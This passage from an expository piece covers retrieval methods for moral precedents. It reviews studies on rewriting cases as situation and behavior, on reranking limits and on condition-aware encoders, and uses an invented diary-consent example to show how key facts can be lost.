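Moral cases are harder to check this way because nobody has a complete list of the facts that can decide them, whereas business questions draw on a limited vocabulary of regions, products and measures. A system for moral cases would also have to drop the entity check, since a useful precedent usually concerns different people and things. It could still check separately for permission, who acted on whom, and whether the act was accidental or deliberate. The most useful feature to copy may be the rule against reusing an answer when a check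 fails, which Case Law Grounding lacks.

The cache's seven misses point to a limit of the design. In all seven, a valid paraphrase scored below the similarity threshold, so the later checks never examined it.

### Rewriting cases as situation and behavior

Rewriting cases before embedding them could help the search find precedents with different wording. Han, Yeom and Kim (2026), in *IREA*, tried this on the related task of matching a story about a moral problem with the norm that applies to it. A story may run to many sentences about particular people, while a norm is one general sentence, so their embeddings are often far apart. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrites each text as a "situation" and a "behavior". For a long account of an unpleasant friend, the situation is that a friend repeatedly treats you disrespectfully, and the behavior is avoiding that friend. The encoder then embeds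 the rewritten texts instead of the originals.

Han and colleagues used 1,466 stories from Scruples, a collection of everyday moral disputes, and 1,818 from NormAd, which covers manners in different countries. Each story has one correct norm. The table shows how often the encoder E5-base-v2 found it. HyDE, the strongest older method with this encoder, has a language model write a likely norm for the story and then searches with that norm.

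| What the search compares | Scruples: first result | Scruples: top ten | NormAd: first result | NormAd: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 21.1% | 49.1% | 21.0% | 71.0% |
| HyDE | 29.7% | 54.1% | 22.3% | 79.6% |
| Rewritten norms, original stories | 19.5% | 47.5% | 24.6% | 78.6% |
| Rewritten stories, original norms | 31.1% | 65.3% | 27.8% | 86.0% |
| Both rewritten (IREA) | 35.5% | 65.5% | 30.3% | 91.1% |

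Most of the gain comes from rewriting the stories, which removes names, events and other details that the norm doesn't mention. Rewriting should also make it easier to match two cases that are worded differently, though Han and colleagues didn't test matching one story to another.

They then gave language models the norms and the original story and asked for a verdict. The results below are the share of correct verdicts.

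| Norms given to the model | Scruples: Qwen2.5-7B | Scruples: GPT-4o-mini | NormAd: Qwen2.5-7B | NormAd: GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 70.7% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| One, found with original texts | 63.8% | 68.6% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| One, found with IREA | 67.9% | 71.8% | 92.9% | 95.3% |
| Five, found with IREA | 71.0% | 78.0% | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| The correct norm | 79.0% | 86.2% | 95.3% | 97.9% |

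On Scruples, GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with a single norm from an ordinary search than with no norm. With better retrieval, it did slightly better than with no norm, but it did far better still when given the correct norm. Even then, it misjudged about one story in seven, so finding the right text doesn't ensure that a model applies it well.

These gains are probably larger than a real store would bring, because Han and colleagues had another language model write a norm to fit each Scruples story. When they instead searched 2,000 norms derived from a separate collection of disputes, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 70.7% with no norms, 66.4% with one retrieved norm and 72.0% with ten. Qwen still gained about eight points with ten norms.

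One of the failures on Scruples involves reversed roles. The narrator secretly read a partner's messages to an ex. The search returned a norm about leaving someone who repeatedly violates your privacy. That norm is on the right subject but is advice for the victim, and the model wrongly approved of what the narrator did.

### Whether consent and intent survive the rewriting

The instructions to the rewriting model don't mention consent or intention. For Scruples, the model is instructed to give the situation that creates the dilemma and the behavior that could be problematic, and to avoid specific names and objects. Han and colleagues say the situation can include intent, consequences and relationships when they matter, but the model has to determine when they do without guidance.

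A good rewriting of the case in which Ana refused might be "Situation: someone has refused you permission to read their private writing. Behavior: reading it anyway." A poor one might be "Situation: you have access to someone's private writing. Behavior: reading it." The case in which Ana agreed could be rewritten the same poor way. The two cases would then have identical text, so any encoder would give them a cosine of exactly 1. The same would happen to the two stories about Omar if both were reduced to someone damaging a neighbour's property.

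Losing the refusal does less harm if the program uses the rewritten text only for searching. Rewriting would also turn Priya's case into one about reading someone's private writing, so it would move up the list along with the near-copy. A later step could then read the originals and find that Priya and Ana had both refused. The refusal is lost for good only if the store keeps just the rewritten text, or if the later step reads nothing else.

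Rewriting can also move a relevant text away from the texts it should match. One norm in the study was that people should consult a partner about major decisions that affect them both. The rewriting model added examples, such as moving to a new city or changing jobs. The search then failed to match the norm with a story about a holiday that one partner had planned without asking the other. Adding a fact about consent to a case could also prevent a match, and the error would be harder to notice because the rewritten case would still read well.

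A version for precedents could add fields for who acted, what the affected person had agreed to and whether the act was deliberate. Each field would need a pointer to the sentence that supports the entry, and an "unknown" option so that the model doesn't have to guess. Han and colleagues didn't test such fields.

### The diary case from search to decision

The example below, which uses invented similarity scores, shows how these parts can work together. The new case is "Tom read Ana's diary after she said he could not", and the store contains both Priya's case and the near-copy in which Ana agreed.

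1. The program searches twice, once with the original text and once with a rewritten version, and merges the two lists. In the first search the near-copy scores 0.96 and Priya's case 0.71, too low for the list. In the second they score 0.93 and 0.90, so both enter the pool.
2. A language model reads the new case together with the full text of each candidate and fills in the deciding facts.
3. The program compares the facts and removes candidates that differ on a point that could change the verdict.
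4. It decides from the remaining precedents, or reports that it has found none.

| | New case | Near-copy | Priya's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Tom read Ana's diary | Tom read Ana's diary | Priya's brother opened her letters |
| What the owner had said | He could not | He could | Leave them alone |
| Recorded verdict | – | Acceptable | Wrong |
| Use | – | Comparison only | Precedent |

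The program doesn't count the near-copy as a vote, but can still show it to the person or model that decides, as a contrast. If a language model decides, the near-copy's verdict and facts could both sway it, as they did with the refund requests.

Nobody has tested this whole sequence on moral cases, and each step can fail. The language model may give both candidates the same grade, as Qwen did for more than a quarter of the NevIR queries, or wrongly record that Priya had agreed. A person can find such errors by checking the original texts, which are still available.

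### Cases the first search never returns

If neither search returns Priya's case, the remaining steps can't bring it back. *LUCid*, a study of AI systems that search their past conversations with a user, states this formally. Let $R$ be the set of relevant cases, $Z_k$ the $k$ cases that the search returns and $Z_m$ the smaller set that the reranker selects from them. Then *LUCid* (2026) gives

$$|R \cap Z_m| \le |R \cap Z_k|$$

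because every selected case was already in the pool.

How much the first search misses varies widely. In *Beyond Recall Saturation* (2026), an embedding model with four billion parameters found about 95% of the relevant documents in two legal collections when it returned 300 candidates. The last 50 candidates added less than one percentage point. In *OntologyBench* (2026), which matches descriptions of symptoms with diseases, the top 50 results contained at least one relevant disease for 82.1% of queries.

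The results are much worse when the connection between query and document is indirect. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) reports that the top 100 results contained 41% of the right documents in a mathematics task and 31% in one about the US Congress. Expanding the list to 1,000 raised these figures to 87% and 51%. Finding a precedent like Priya's, which shares a moral point but few words with the new case, may resemble these tasks more than searching the legal collections. A longer list helps but gives the second step more chances to go wrong. Reranking the top 100 with a 27-billion-parameter language model raised nDCG@10 from 0.187 to 0.281 on the Congress task but lowered it from 0.211 to 0.080 on a task about writing.

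A different kind of search can find documents that a longer list from the same encoder would miss. In *CoDeR*, Yin, Tang and Du (2026) train a second encoder to score whether a document satisfies the query's condition. They train it on documents about the same topic, some of which satisfy the condition and some of which violate it. In one version of their method, this encoder only rescores the documents that the ordinary search finds. In the other, it also searches the whole collection, and the program merges the two lists before ranking them.

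On three small test sets, the method reduced the share of searches that put a document violating the condition in the top two. The share fell from 72.6% with the best competing method to 49.0% for negation, from 73.5% to 52.9% for antonyms and from 53.9% to 48.1% for exclusions. About half of the searches still put such a document in the top two, so a later step has to read the candidates. The second encoder also embeds each text separately, and a precedent far from the new case in both embedding spaces does not enter the candidate pool.
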